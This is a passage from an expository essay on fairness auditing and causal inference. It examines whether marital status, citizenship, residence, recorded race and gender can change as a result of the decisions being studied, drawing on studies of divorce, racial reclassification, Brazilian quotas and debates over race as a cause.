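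Losing a job can end a marriage too. Kerwin Charles and Melvin Stephens's *Job Displacement, Disability, and Divorce* (2004) used a long-running survey of American couples and found that divorce became more likely after one spouse was laid off, but not after a plant closure or a disability, although all three reduce income. They suggest that people learn something about their spouse from a layoff, whereas a closure can happen to anyone. Later evidence from Sweden casts some doubt on this explanation. Marcus Eliason's *Lost Jobs, Broken Marriages* (2012) used Swedish registers to follow couples for 12 years after workplaces closed in 1987. Couples in which the husband had lost his job had 13 per cent more divorces than similar couples. The estimate for wives' job losses was nearly as large but not statistically significant.

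The best-known experiment is also the most disputed. From 1970, researchers in Seattle and Denver offered a guaranteed minimum income to families chosen at random from a group of about 4,800. Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that Black and white couples with the guarantee broke up at rates about 40 to 60 per cent higher than couples without it, perhaps because wives no longer needed a husband's wage. Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the data in 1990 and found that the payments had no real effect on break-ups. They objected that the original analysis had included couples without children and had not separated the effect of the payments from that of a job-training programme that some families also received. Hannan and Tuma defended their result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a guaranteed income breaks up marriages, though it shows that the result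 can depend heavily on which couples the analyst includes.

For a single loan, the error is probably small. If 10 of every 100 couples would divorce over 12 years anyway, Eliason's 13 per cent increase would add about one more divorce, and being refused a loan is usually a milder shock than losing a job. In the earlier example of the benefits rule, by contrast, 20 of the 100 married people changed groups. An error that large is plausible for a reform like Sweden's, which gave couples a direct reason to marry.

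### Four repairs

The simplest fix is to record marital status before the decision and not update it afterwards. In *MIMIC-IF*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021) used hospital records of about 43,000 intensive care stays to check whether doctors' use of ventilators, and predictions of who would die, differed between groups. Marital status was one of their five protected attributes, and they could easily apply this fix because being put on a ventilator can't change whether a patient was married on arrival. For the Swedish pension reform, the same fix would work only if the analyst used records from before the announcement.

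American lenders generally may not ask about marital status when someone applies alone for an unsecured loan, unless the applicant lives in a state where spouses own most property jointly. Mortgage lenders must ask, but only whether the applicant is married, unmarried or separated. "Unmarried" covers single, divorced and widowed people, so an analyst could not tell from these records whether a bank rejected only divorced applicants.

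The date on which marital status is recorded can also decide a case. In *Hodge v. Canada* (2004), a woman had left her partner of about twenty years, alleging abuse, some months before he died. Canada paid a survivor's pension to unmarried partners only if the couple were living together at the time of death, but a separated wife could still qualify. The Supreme Court compared her with divorced women, who also got no pension, and she lost. If it had used her status from a year earlier, it would have compared her with wives.

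Another solution is to randomise the marital status that a decision-maker believes a person has. Sascha Becker, Ana Fernandes and Doris Weichselbaumer did this in *Discrimination in Hiring Based on Potential and Realized Fertility* (2019). They sent about 9,000 fictitious applications to employers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, where CVs often state marital status. For part-time jobs, employers responded less favourably to married women without children than to single women without children, apparently because they expected the married women to become pregnant. There was no such difference for full-time jobs. Nobody in the experiment actually marries, so changes in marital status cannot distort the result. But the method shows only how employers respond to applications, so it could not have shown whom Sweden's pension reform would hurt.

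Where the data allow, it is better to group people by both sex and marital status, as they stood before the decision, than to treat marital status as a stand-in for sex. Grouping by both would have revealed the contrast between wives and other women in the Adult data without assuming that either trait explained it. Treating marital status as a stand-in fits the history of the American credit law and the flight attendant's case, and has the advantage that sex stays fixed when marital status changes. But it doesn't fit *Miron*, where the insurer would have refused an unmarried woman just as readily. A lender that turned away divorced men and women at the same rate would also pass a test for sex discrimination.

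The last option is to drop marital status. Dropping it from a lender's model is sensible, and United States law largely requires it. Dropping it from the audit is harder to justify, because the model may still use features that reveal a divorce, such as a recent change of surname or the closing of a joint account, and an auditor without marital records would not notice. Leaving marital status out is easier to defend when the study concerns a policy that strongly affects marriage and there is no record of marital status from before the policy, since comparing groups whose membership is shifting could be worse than making no comparison. The analyst could then study marriage as one of the policy's outcomes.

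### Religion, citizenship and residence

Most of the causes of a person's religion lie in childhood, and a lender needs to know few of them. Ordinary decisions about credit or training rarely lead anyone to convert, so an analyst comparing outcomes over a few years can treat religion much like race. Religion is legally easier to leave than a marriage, however, because leaving it requires no court.

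Citizenship is hard for a person to change because it depends on a government's consent, but a policy can change it easily. Some Swiss towns used to decide applications by local referendum. In a 2019 study, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Dalston Ward compared applicants who had narrowly won with those who had narrowly lost, and found that citizenship raised earnings by about $5,000 a year over the next 15 years. The study of Swiss training programmes used citizenship as a fixed background variable, but an analyst of naturalisation policy can't, because the policy affects who becomes a citizen.

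Residence is the least stable of the three. Saxena and colleagues argue that a postcode can nonetheless be immutable for poor families, because landlords often reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Moving to Opportunity experiment of the 1990s supports this only in part. American officials offered some families in public housing a voucher that they could use only in areas with little poverty. Even with the money, slightly fewer than half of those families moved, which suggests that the obstacles were real. But an analyst who grouped the families by their address after the experiment would have confused the effect of the vouchers with differences between neighbourhoods.

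A neighbourhood's wealth and its residents' incomes affect each other, as marriage and income do. In *Causal Multi-Level Fairness*, Mhasawade and Chunara (2021) propose a way to make predictions fair with respect to both a person's race and the wealth of their area. Their method requires that no individual feature in the model cause the neighbourhood attribute. If that attribute is average local income, each resident's income is one of its causes, so the method's conditions for a fair prediction no longer hold.

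## Whether race and gender are themselves fixed

Governments can change who is married or who is a citizen. Whether they can also change a person's race or gender depends on what the words mean. "Race" can refer to a person's ancestry, the category recorded in a file, or the race other people take the person to be. "Gender" can refer to sex at birth, the entry on a document, the person's own sense of identity, or what others see. These usually match, but only ancestry and sex at birth are certain to stay the same whatever a bank or a government does.

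### From ancestry to a box on a form

Ancestry and sex at birth are therefore pre-treatment in any study of a decision about an adult. But analysts seldom have data on ancestry. They usually have the racial category that somebody ticked on a form, and officials can change the categories. As Saperstein and Penner (2012) point out in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, the US census could have listed the same person as "Hindu" in 1920, "White" in 1940, "Other" in 1960 and "Asian" in 1980.

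| What the analyst uses | Can a later decision change it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry | No | |
| Sex at birth | No | |
| Race on record | Yes | A university reserves places for Black students |
| Sex or gender on record | Yes | A government changes its passport rules |
| Race or gender that others perceive | Yes | An experimenter changes the name on a résumé |

### Race on record after prison or unemployment

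Saperstein and Penner used a survey of 12,686 Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. At the end of almost every round of interviews until 1998, the interviewer classified the person as black, white or "other". By then the interviewer had heard about the person's work, income and family, so the classification could reflect these as well as appearance.

About 6 per cent of these classifications differed from the same person's in the previous survey, and 20 per cent of the people had at least one change. Based on Saperstein and Penner's counts, 84 per cent of the changes were between white and "other", and only 12 per cent were between black and white.

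They then tested whether the changes followed a fall in social position by comparing people whom interviewers had classified the same way in the previous survey. The results are given as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People interviewed in prison, in the current survey or an earlier one, had 0.71 times the odds of being classified as white that others had, and 1.41 times the odds of being classified as black. For people who had been unemployed for a long spell, the figures were 0.75 and 1.39. Married parents, by contrast, had 1.31 times the odds of being classified as white that single people without children had.

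An odds ratio of 0.71 makes little difference to someone whom nearly everyone sees as white. It lowers a 96 per cent chance of being classified as white to about 94.5 per cent, but a 50 per cent chance to 41.5 per cent. Among people whom interviewers had classified as white and who had never been unemployed for long, 96 per cent of those who stayed in work were classified as white again on the next form, compared with 95 per cent of those who lost their jobs. The predicted chance fell further, from 96 to 85 per cent, for a married father who became single, poor and unemployed and went to prison.

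How people identified themselves followed a similar pattern, although the survey asked about this only in 1979 and 2002. Long unemployment roughly doubled the odds that someone identified as black in 2002, controlling for their answer in 1979. Prison made people less likely to identify as white but had no statistically significant effect on whether they identified as black.

If these effects are real, recorded race can be a post-treatment variable. A refused loan could push someone into poverty, and poverty could make the next official less likely to record them as white. The white group would then lose some of its poorest members, so the measured gap between white people and everyone else would widen even if nobody's circumstances changed further.

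### How much of it is random error?

Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon replied in 2016 that clerical mistakes could produce the same results. This is surprising, because random mistakes might seem unable to favour one direction. Gullickson, in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*, explains how they can, using a simulated population in which nobody's race changes. Of 10,000 people, 1,000 belong to a disadvantaged group with 20 per cent unemployment, while the rest have 10 per cent. Let D₁ and D₂ be 1 if the records put a person in the disadvantaged group at the first and second dates, and let U₂ be 1 if the person is unemployed at the second. The usual model is:

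log odds(D₂ = 1) = b₀ + b₁D₁ + b₂U₂

The number b₂ is supposed to measure how unemployment affects recorded race. Suppose that 1 per cent of the records are wrong at each date. Most people who appear to leave the disadvantaged group never belonged to it; a clerk put them there by mistake at the first date. Only about 11 per cent of them are unemployed, compared with 20 per cent of those who appear to stay, so unemployment seems to keep people in the disadvantaged group. In Gullickson's simulations b₂ averaged 0.40, meaning that unemployment appeared to raise the odds by about half when its true effect was zero.

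Kramer and colleagues ran a similar test on the real survey. They set everyone's 1979 racial identity to match their 2002 answer, then changed 1.6 per cent of the 1979 answers at random, the share that had really changed between black and non-black. The false effects were about as large as those in the original study.

In *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner (2016) objected that this test put all the errors in the earlier answers. They repeated it 1,000 times with errors split between the two dates. For the interviewers' classifications, they picked one of each person's classifications as the true one and added enough random changes to match the number in the real data. The table compares some of their original estimates, in log odds, with the averages that random error alone produced.

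| Outcome and experience | Original estimate | Random error alone | Simulations with an effect at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies as black, after unemployment | 0.76 | 0.37 | 2% |
| Identifies as black, after prison | 0.27 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Interviewer notes black, after unemployment | 0.32 | 0.33 | 54% |
| Interviewer notes black, after prison | 0.32 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Interviewer notes white, after unemployment | −0.29 | −0.26 | 2% |
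| Interviewer notes white, after prison | −0.33 | −0.28 | 7% |

Saperstein and Penner conclude that error is not the only explanation. The top row supports them, but the other rows support them much less. Random error reproduces the whole effect of unemployment on being classified as black, and most of the effect on being classified as white. However, the simulation assumes that every change was a mistake, so it shows only how large the false effect could be.

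A better method compares each person only with themselves at other times. Gullickson found that random error did not systematically bias its results. Saperstein and Penner had also tried it, and several of their effects remained. But Hannon and DeFina (2015), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, call such results "extremely fragile". In their reanalysis, people were no more likely to be classified as black when the interview took place in prison.

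Critics also disagree with Saperstein and Penner about whose recorded race changes. A summary by the Russell Sage Foundation quotes the sociologist Richard Alba and co-authors, who found very little change among non-Hispanic white and black people. Much of the remaining change came from Hispanic people, whom interviewers listed sometimes as white and sometimes as "other" because they had no category for them. Gullickson replies that this is not an error, since an error occurs only when the form fails to record what the person filling it in meant. If Hispanic people move from "white" to "other" when they lose status, the records show something real about how race works.

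Random errors only make recorded race less accurate, but changes caused by the decision being studied make it a post-treatment variable. The evidence that events change recorded race is weak for prison and somewhat better for unemployment. An analyst comparing black and white borrowers after one loan decision probably has little reason to worry about such changes. An analyst comparing Hispanic borrowers with others should be more careful and use the answer on the original application.

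### Changed census answers and university quotas

Much larger datasets confirm that people's answers about race change, but they don't show why. *America's Churning Races* (2014), by Carolyn Liebler and co-authors, links the answers that 162 million people gave in the American censuses of 2000 and 2010. It reports that about 9.8 million of them, or 6.1 per cent, had a different race or Hispanic origin recorded the second time. The linked records do not represent the whole population. One member of a household also usually answers for everyone, so some answers may have changed only because a different member filled in the form.

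People with mixed or Indigenous ancestry change their answers most. A review, *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, cites a follow-up to the 2000 census in which only 40 per cent of those who had listed several races did so again. *The stability of ethnic identity in England and Wales 2001–2011* cites Australian research on people who identified as Indigenous in 2006. Five years later, about 10 per cent of them had chosen a non-Indigenous category or left the question blank.

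Chen and Li (2025), in *Changing self-identification among immigrants in the United States*, looked for changes in self-identification without linking individuals' answers across surveys. They grouped immigrants by year of arrival and followed 46 racial and ethnic categories in surveys from 2000 to 2021. A group that arrived in 1995 can only shrink as its members die or leave, so if more of them report a certain race over time, some must have changed their answers. The number who identified as white together with another race rose significantly, as did the number who wrote in a category that was not on the form. However, this method can't distinguish a change in identity from a change in how the government asks about race and codes the answers. In 2020 the Census Bureau redesigned the race question and began to code more of what people wrote in, so many people who had previously counted as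 one race now counted as several.

Unlike these studies, research from Brazil tests the effect of a particular policy. In July 2004 the University of Brasília began to reserve 20 per cent of its places for applicants who identified as black. In *Endogenous Race in Brazil*, Francis and Tannuri-Pianto (2010) used admissions data and their own survey of students to study how people described themselves. In the version published in 2013, they conclude that the quotas significantly affected self-reported race, as did family income and the race of each parent. Self-reports shifted toward "black" and darker categories, and the shift lasted after the students had left the university.

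This could mislead an analyst. Suppose that 200 applicants would identify as black without a quota and that 20 of them, or 10 per cent, would get in. With the quota, another 50 applicants identify as black, and the university admits 40 of the 250, or 16 per cent. If 28 of those 40 come from the original 200, that group's admission rate has risen only to 14 per cent. An analyst who used the race on each year's forms would report a gain of 6 percentage points, although the people the policy was meant to help had gained only 4. Comparing married and unmarried Swedes after the pension reform involves the same mistake.

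The 50 newcomers may have been answering honestly, because many Brazilians have both African and European ancestors and could reasonably describe themselves in more than one way. The university at first had a panel check applicants' photographs. In 2007 the panel accepted one identical twin as black and rejected the other, though the university later reversed the decision. The twins had the same ancestry, so only the panel's perception can explain the difference. Many Brazilian universities now use commissions to check what applicants say about their race.

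### Sex at birth, gender identity and documents

Recorded gender is far more stable than recorded race, and for most people it matches their sex at birth. In the American survey, the gender that interviewers recorded changed between surveys for only 0.27 per cent of people, compared with almost 6 per cent for race. Saperstein and Penner doubt that all of these changes in gender were mistakes, since judging someone's gender also depends on social expectations.

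For transgender people it may not. The Williams Institute, a research centre in California, estimated in 2025 that about 1 per cent of Americans aged 13 and over identify as transgender. A transgender woman may have "male" on her original birth certificate, "female" on her driving licence, and either on her bank's files. Which of these the law means by "sex" varies. Britain's Supreme Court held in April 2025 that the Equality Act refers to biological sex, even for someone who has legally changed the sex on her birth certificate. (The US Supreme Court read a ban on sex discrimination in education in a similar way in *B. P. J.*)

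Policies can also change what documents say. From 2021, Americans could choose the sex marker on their passports. In January 2025 the State Department began issuing passports that showed only sex at birth, and in November the Supreme Court let it continue during a lawsuit. An analyst who took sex from passports could therefore record the same person as a woman in 2024 and a man in 2026. In Germany, by contrast, adults have been able to change their legal gender by declaration at a registry office since November 2024. They had to give three months' notice, and thousands did so before the law took effect. Legal gender thus responded to an announced reform, much as marriage did in Sweden.

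The number of people involved is small, so changed records barely affect an average for all women or all men. They matter more in other ways:

- **Hidden gaps:** Suppose a bank has 10,000 female and 10,000 male applicants, grouped by how they identify, and each group includes 100 transgender people. If the bank approves 70 per cent of other applicants but only 50 per cent of transgender ones, its approval rate is 69.8 per cent for both women and men. A comparison of the sexes shows no gap at all. To find the problem, the analyst needs both sex at birth and current identity.
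- **Broken links:** In England, patients who change the gender on their health records receive a new NHS number. Unless someone connects the two files, a study that follows patients over time may count one person as two and lose the medical history.
- **False positives:** In the 2021 census of England and Wales, 262,000 people answered that their gender identity differed from their sex at birth. The rate was unusually high among people who spoke little English, and statisticians later accepted that some had probably misread the question. About 45 million people answered it, so if just one in a thousand made this mistake, they would account for a sixth of the total.

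Recording sex at birth avoids the first two kinds of change, but it doesn't always suit the purpose. A bank clerk who treats women worse will treat anyone who looks like a woman that way, whatever sex is on their birth certificate.

### Perceived race as the treatment

So far race and gender have served to sort people into groups. If race is itself the treatment, its supposed fixity becomes an obstacle. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that attributes such as race cannot be causes:

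1. The effect of a cause on a person is the difference between what happens to her with the cause and what would have happened to her without it.
2. This difference has a meaning only if the same person could have been in either situation.
3. Race is an attribute of a person, not something that someone could have given or withheld.
4. Race therefore has no effect on anyone, in this sense of "effect".

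The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin used the slogan "no causation without manipulation" for the view that something can be a cause only if it could be changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if humans can't change it. For instance, nobody can move the moon, yet it causes the tides. That is a good answer if the rule requires that people be able to make the change. But everyone understands what it would mean for the moon to be somewhere else, whereas it is much less clear what it would mean for a particular woman to have different ancestors and still be the same woman.

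Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid the problem by studying perceptions of a trait, such as the race that an employer infers from the name Emily or Lakisha. Treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait, so everything earlier, including the applicant's schooling, is pre-treatment, and an analyst can adjust for it. If the treatment were a trait fixed at birth, nearly everything about a person would come after it.

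Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black people apply for a job, and that fewer of the Black applicants have strong qualifications because they went to worse schools. (The numbers are invented.)

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number with strong qualifications | 60 | 30 |
| Number with weak qualifications | 40 | 70 |
| Interview rate, strong qualifications | 50% | 40% |
| Interview rate, weak qualifications | 20% | 10% |
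| Interview rate, everyone | 38% | 19% |

Y(w) is whether the employer would interview an applicant it perceived as white, Y(b) is whether it would interview the same applicant if it perceived her as Black, and X is her qualifications. Among applicants with X = x, the effect of perceived race is the average of Y(w) − Y(b). If perceived race is unrelated to anything else that affects whether applicants with the same qualifications get an interview, this effect is 10 percentage points for both strong and weak applicants.

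The remaining 9 points of the gap come from schooling. The share with strong qualifications is 30 points lower among Black applicants, and strong qualifications raise the interview rate by 30 points in either group, so schooling lowers Black applicants' overall interview rate by 0.3 × 30 = 9 points. The method leaves these 9 points out. They are still a disadvantage, and perhaps the result of racism by a school board, but this employer didn't cause them.

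That exclusion is a moral choice as much as a statistical one. In *Timing Is Everything*, a 2007 post that sets out the idea, Greiner writes that it works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for what happened earlier. American law usually excuses employers in this way. But a university might spend less on women's sports because its female students show less interest in them. Greiner thinks we may want to hold the university responsible anyway, because stereotypes probably shaped the women's preferences. An analyst could not then take their interest in sport as given.

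An employer can also be responsible for the earlier gap. If the firm in the example had offered its internships only at mostly white colleges, it would have caused some of the 9 points, and the analyst should count treatment as starting when it chose the colleges. The analyst also should not adjust for anything that comes after the first perception, such as interview marks.

The same design works for marital status, as in the experiment with fictitious applications to German, Austrian and Swiss employers. A real applicant could divorce but couldn't change her ancestry, but this difference doesn't matter because the experiment changes neither. The perception doesn't have to be correct either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an employer who fires someone for being a woman commits sex discrimination even if the person is not a woman. Whether a trait is immutable therefore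 doesn't matter for causal inference in a study of perceptions. The treatment is a belief that could have been different, and the analyst needs to know only when the decision-maker formed it.

### Can an analyst separate sex from its effects?

Other critics think that the trouble with race and sex as causes goes deeper than whether anyone can change them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, object to drawing sex as one point in a causal graph with arrows leading to its effects. Such a graph assumes "modularity", which means that an analyst could alter any one arrow and leave the others as they were. Their argument runs:

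1. To separate the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects, the arrows in the graph must be modular.
2. Some of the things that researchers draw as effects of sex, such as which subjects people think suit women, are part of what it is to be a woman in our society.
3. Changing these would therefore change what "woman" means, and with it how being a woman affects everything else.
4. The arrows are not modular, so the graph misrepresents how sex works.

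They compare sex with being Catholic. A researcher could draw an arrow in a causal diagram from "Catholic" to "attends Mass on Sunday" and ask what effect being Catholic would have without Mass attendance. That question makes sense for one lapsed Catholic. But if all Catholics went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, Catholicism would be a different religion, and being Catholic might no longer affect people's lives as it does now. Going to Mass is part of what makes someone Catholic, just as hydrogen atoms are part of what makes a molecule water.

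In the Berkeley admissions case, researchers usually draw one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, and treat only the second as possible discrimination by the university. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex and itself a reason to worry about sex discrimination. They prefer diagrams that show which practices make up a category, so people can argue about which uses of it are wrong.

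The argument is strongest against questions about a whole society and weaker against questions about one admissions officer. Nobody knows how American women would fare if no one connected sex with careers, and no graph based on today's data can settle the question. But if a single application had carried a man's name, the meaning of "man" would have stayed the same, and the officer might still have decided differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can depart from the usual pattern, as the lapsed Catholic does, but they deny that such cases isolate the effect of the category.

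In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the idea that racial discrimination is the effect of changing the race of otherwise identical people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the criticism to perception in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, where they examine the common assumption that the effect of perceived race is the same as direct discrimination.

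Whether an experiment with names measures the effect of race alone depends on what race is taken to be. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with names common among white people got about 50 per cent more replies than those with names common among Black people. But S. Michael Gaddis later found that people are less likely to recognise a name as Black if well-educated Black mothers tend to choose it. An employer who reads "Lakisha" may therefore perceive both a race and a social class. Someone who sees race as partly a matter of class stereotypes would call the whole difference in replies an effect of race, while someone who thinks of race as ancestry or skin colour would attribute part of it to class. The experiment measures the effect of the names, and its result is compatible with either view.

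### Which facts to hold fixed

Hu raised a further problem in 2025, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, for any test like the one in *Bostock* that asks whether a person would have fared better if only her sex had been different. Suppose a manager makes advances to a female employee and fires her for refusing. Applying the test means imagining that she had been a man. If the manager would still be attracted to her, he would still make advances and fire her for refusing, so her sex made no difference. If he is attracted only to women, he would not make advances and she would keep her job, so her sex did make a difference.

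The choice of which version to use depends on whether losing a job because of another person's sexual attraction counts as losing it because of one's sex. The test was supposed to determine that, so the reasoning is circular.

*Bostock* depended on a choice of this kind. When the majority imagined a woman in the gay employee's place, it kept the attraction to men the same. Justice Alito, dissenting, kept the fact of being gay the same. The employer would also have fired a woman who was attracted to women, so in his comparison the employee's sex made no difference. Data about the employer could not settle the disagreement, because both sides agreed about what it would have done.

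Such comparisons are still useful despite Hu's point. An analyst can calculate both versions, and an employer that does worse on both has little excuse. In many cases the two versions give the same answer. If a clerk rejects every form with "Black" in the box for race, it hardly matters what else the analyst holds fixed. That choice matters more when a decision depends on something closely tied to the trait, such as sexual attraction or, in the Alabama job case, dreadlocks. The analyst then has to defend the choice on moral or legal grounds, and a causal graph can only show what follows from it.

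### Dividing race into parts

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as having many parts and propose to study them separately. In the United States, these parts include skin colour, names, accents and neighbourhoods, and several of them can vary without the rest. Sen and Wasow recommend two designs. In the first, researchers expose people to a racial cue, such as a name on a résumé, and in the second, they compare members of the same racial group who differ in one part. The Moving to Opportunity vouchers would suit the second design, since most of the families were Black or Hispanic and chance decided which of them got help to leave a poor neighbourhood.

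This answers Holland, because an experimenter can manipulate each part. A government could also use the results, since it can move families or hide names from employers. But testing each part separately could miss how the parts work together. A Black-sounding name might not hurt an applicant with an address in a rich suburb, but greatly hurt one with an address in a poor district. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could also reply to *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* that a name counts as a racial cue only because of everything else that people associate with race.

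*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) defends the idea that race itself can cause worse treatment, treating race as a high-level description of many detailed facts. Temperature, similarly, consists of the motion of molecules, and nobody can change it without changing that motion, yet a high temperature can still cause a burn. In the same way, race can consist partly of social facts and still explain why a landlord turned someone away.

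The comparison works for temperature because the details of how molecules move seldom matter: at the same high temperature, they can move in countless ways, and all of them will burn a hand. The effect of race can depend more on the details. If a landlord rejects everyone he perceives as Black, whatever their accent, job or address, it is reasonable to call race the cause. If he rejects Black applicants only when their references are poor, but accepts white applicants with equally poor references, race has no single effect, and an analyst should report its effect separately for people with good and bad references.

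Tolbert takes a more cautious view in *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, and thinks it reasonable to make no judgement about whether race is a cause, because causal inference depends on conditions that must first be shown to hold. Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, describes a remaining tension. Most scholars now define race partly by the social inequalities that go with it, but the leading theories of causation define a cause by the difference it makes when other things are equal.

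An analyst can leave this dispute open when the treatment is a bank's decision and race only sorts the applicants into groups. If a new lending rule lowers approval rates for Black applicants by 5 percentage points more than for white applicants, that difference is an effect of the rule, whether or not race is a cause. The analyst still has to say whose description of race defines the groups, and use that description as it stood before the rule could change it.
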